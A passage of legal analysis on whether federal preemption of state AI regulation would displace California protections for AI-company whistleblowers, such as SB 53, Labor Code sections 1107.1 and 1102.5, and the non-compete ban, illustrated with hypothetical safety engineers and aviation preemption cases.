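Congress can override state law (*preemption*), and how far it does so depends mostly on the wording of the federal act. An act barring states from regulating the development of frontier models would almost certainly displace SB 53's frameworks and incident reports. It would probably also displace section 1107.1, even though that section is in the Labor Code, because it applies only to frontier developers and defines the dangers in terms of AI models. Ruth could then lose her protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, unless Congress made an exception for whistleblowers or passed protections of its own.

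Section 1102.5 is in a stronger position because it has applied to every industry since 1984 and doesn't mention AI. The House version of the 2025 ban exempted general laws that treated AI systems the same way as comparable technology, and other bills may well do something similar.

But even a general state law can give way where federal law controls a whole field, as it does aviation safety. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the Federal Aviation Act blocked a flight engineer's retaliation claims under California law. He had complained that the airline let a sick pilot fly, and his claims would have required a court to rule on pilots' medical fitness, which federal rules govern. Another appeals court held in 2002 that a different federal law, on airline deregulation, blocked a flight attendant's claim under Minnesota's whistleblower statute, but it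 abandoned that position in 2017. If Congress took over the regulation of frontier model safety as completely as it has aviation safety, a developer could argue that no court can decide a safety engineer's retaliation claim without judging the developer's tests. These cases do not settle whether that argument would succeed.

Even if section 1102.5 survived, it would protect fewer reports without SB 53. Helen, the engineer whose logs contradicted her company's account of its tests, could no longer rely on SB 53's ban on false statements. She might still argue that the company had deceived consumers, which other laws forbid. If a company skipped a test but never lied about it, an engineer who reported this might have no violation to point to, as was the case in 2024. If Congress replaced SB 53 with federal safety duties, section 1102.5 would cover reports that a developer had violated them,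 because it also applies to federal law.

The non-compete ban, Section 16600, would be the hardest of these laws to displace by accident. It has governed all kinds of work since 1872, and a researcher's right to join a competitor does not directly affect how a model is trained or tested. Congress would probably have to pass a law about non-competes to override the ban.

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on general laws, but it is more vulnerable to a federal ban on state regulation of AI development than an employee's claim that OpenAI fired her illegally. Bonta is asking a court to use those laws to change how the company tests its models, which such a ban might well forbid. In the employee's case, the court would mainly have to decide why she lost her job.
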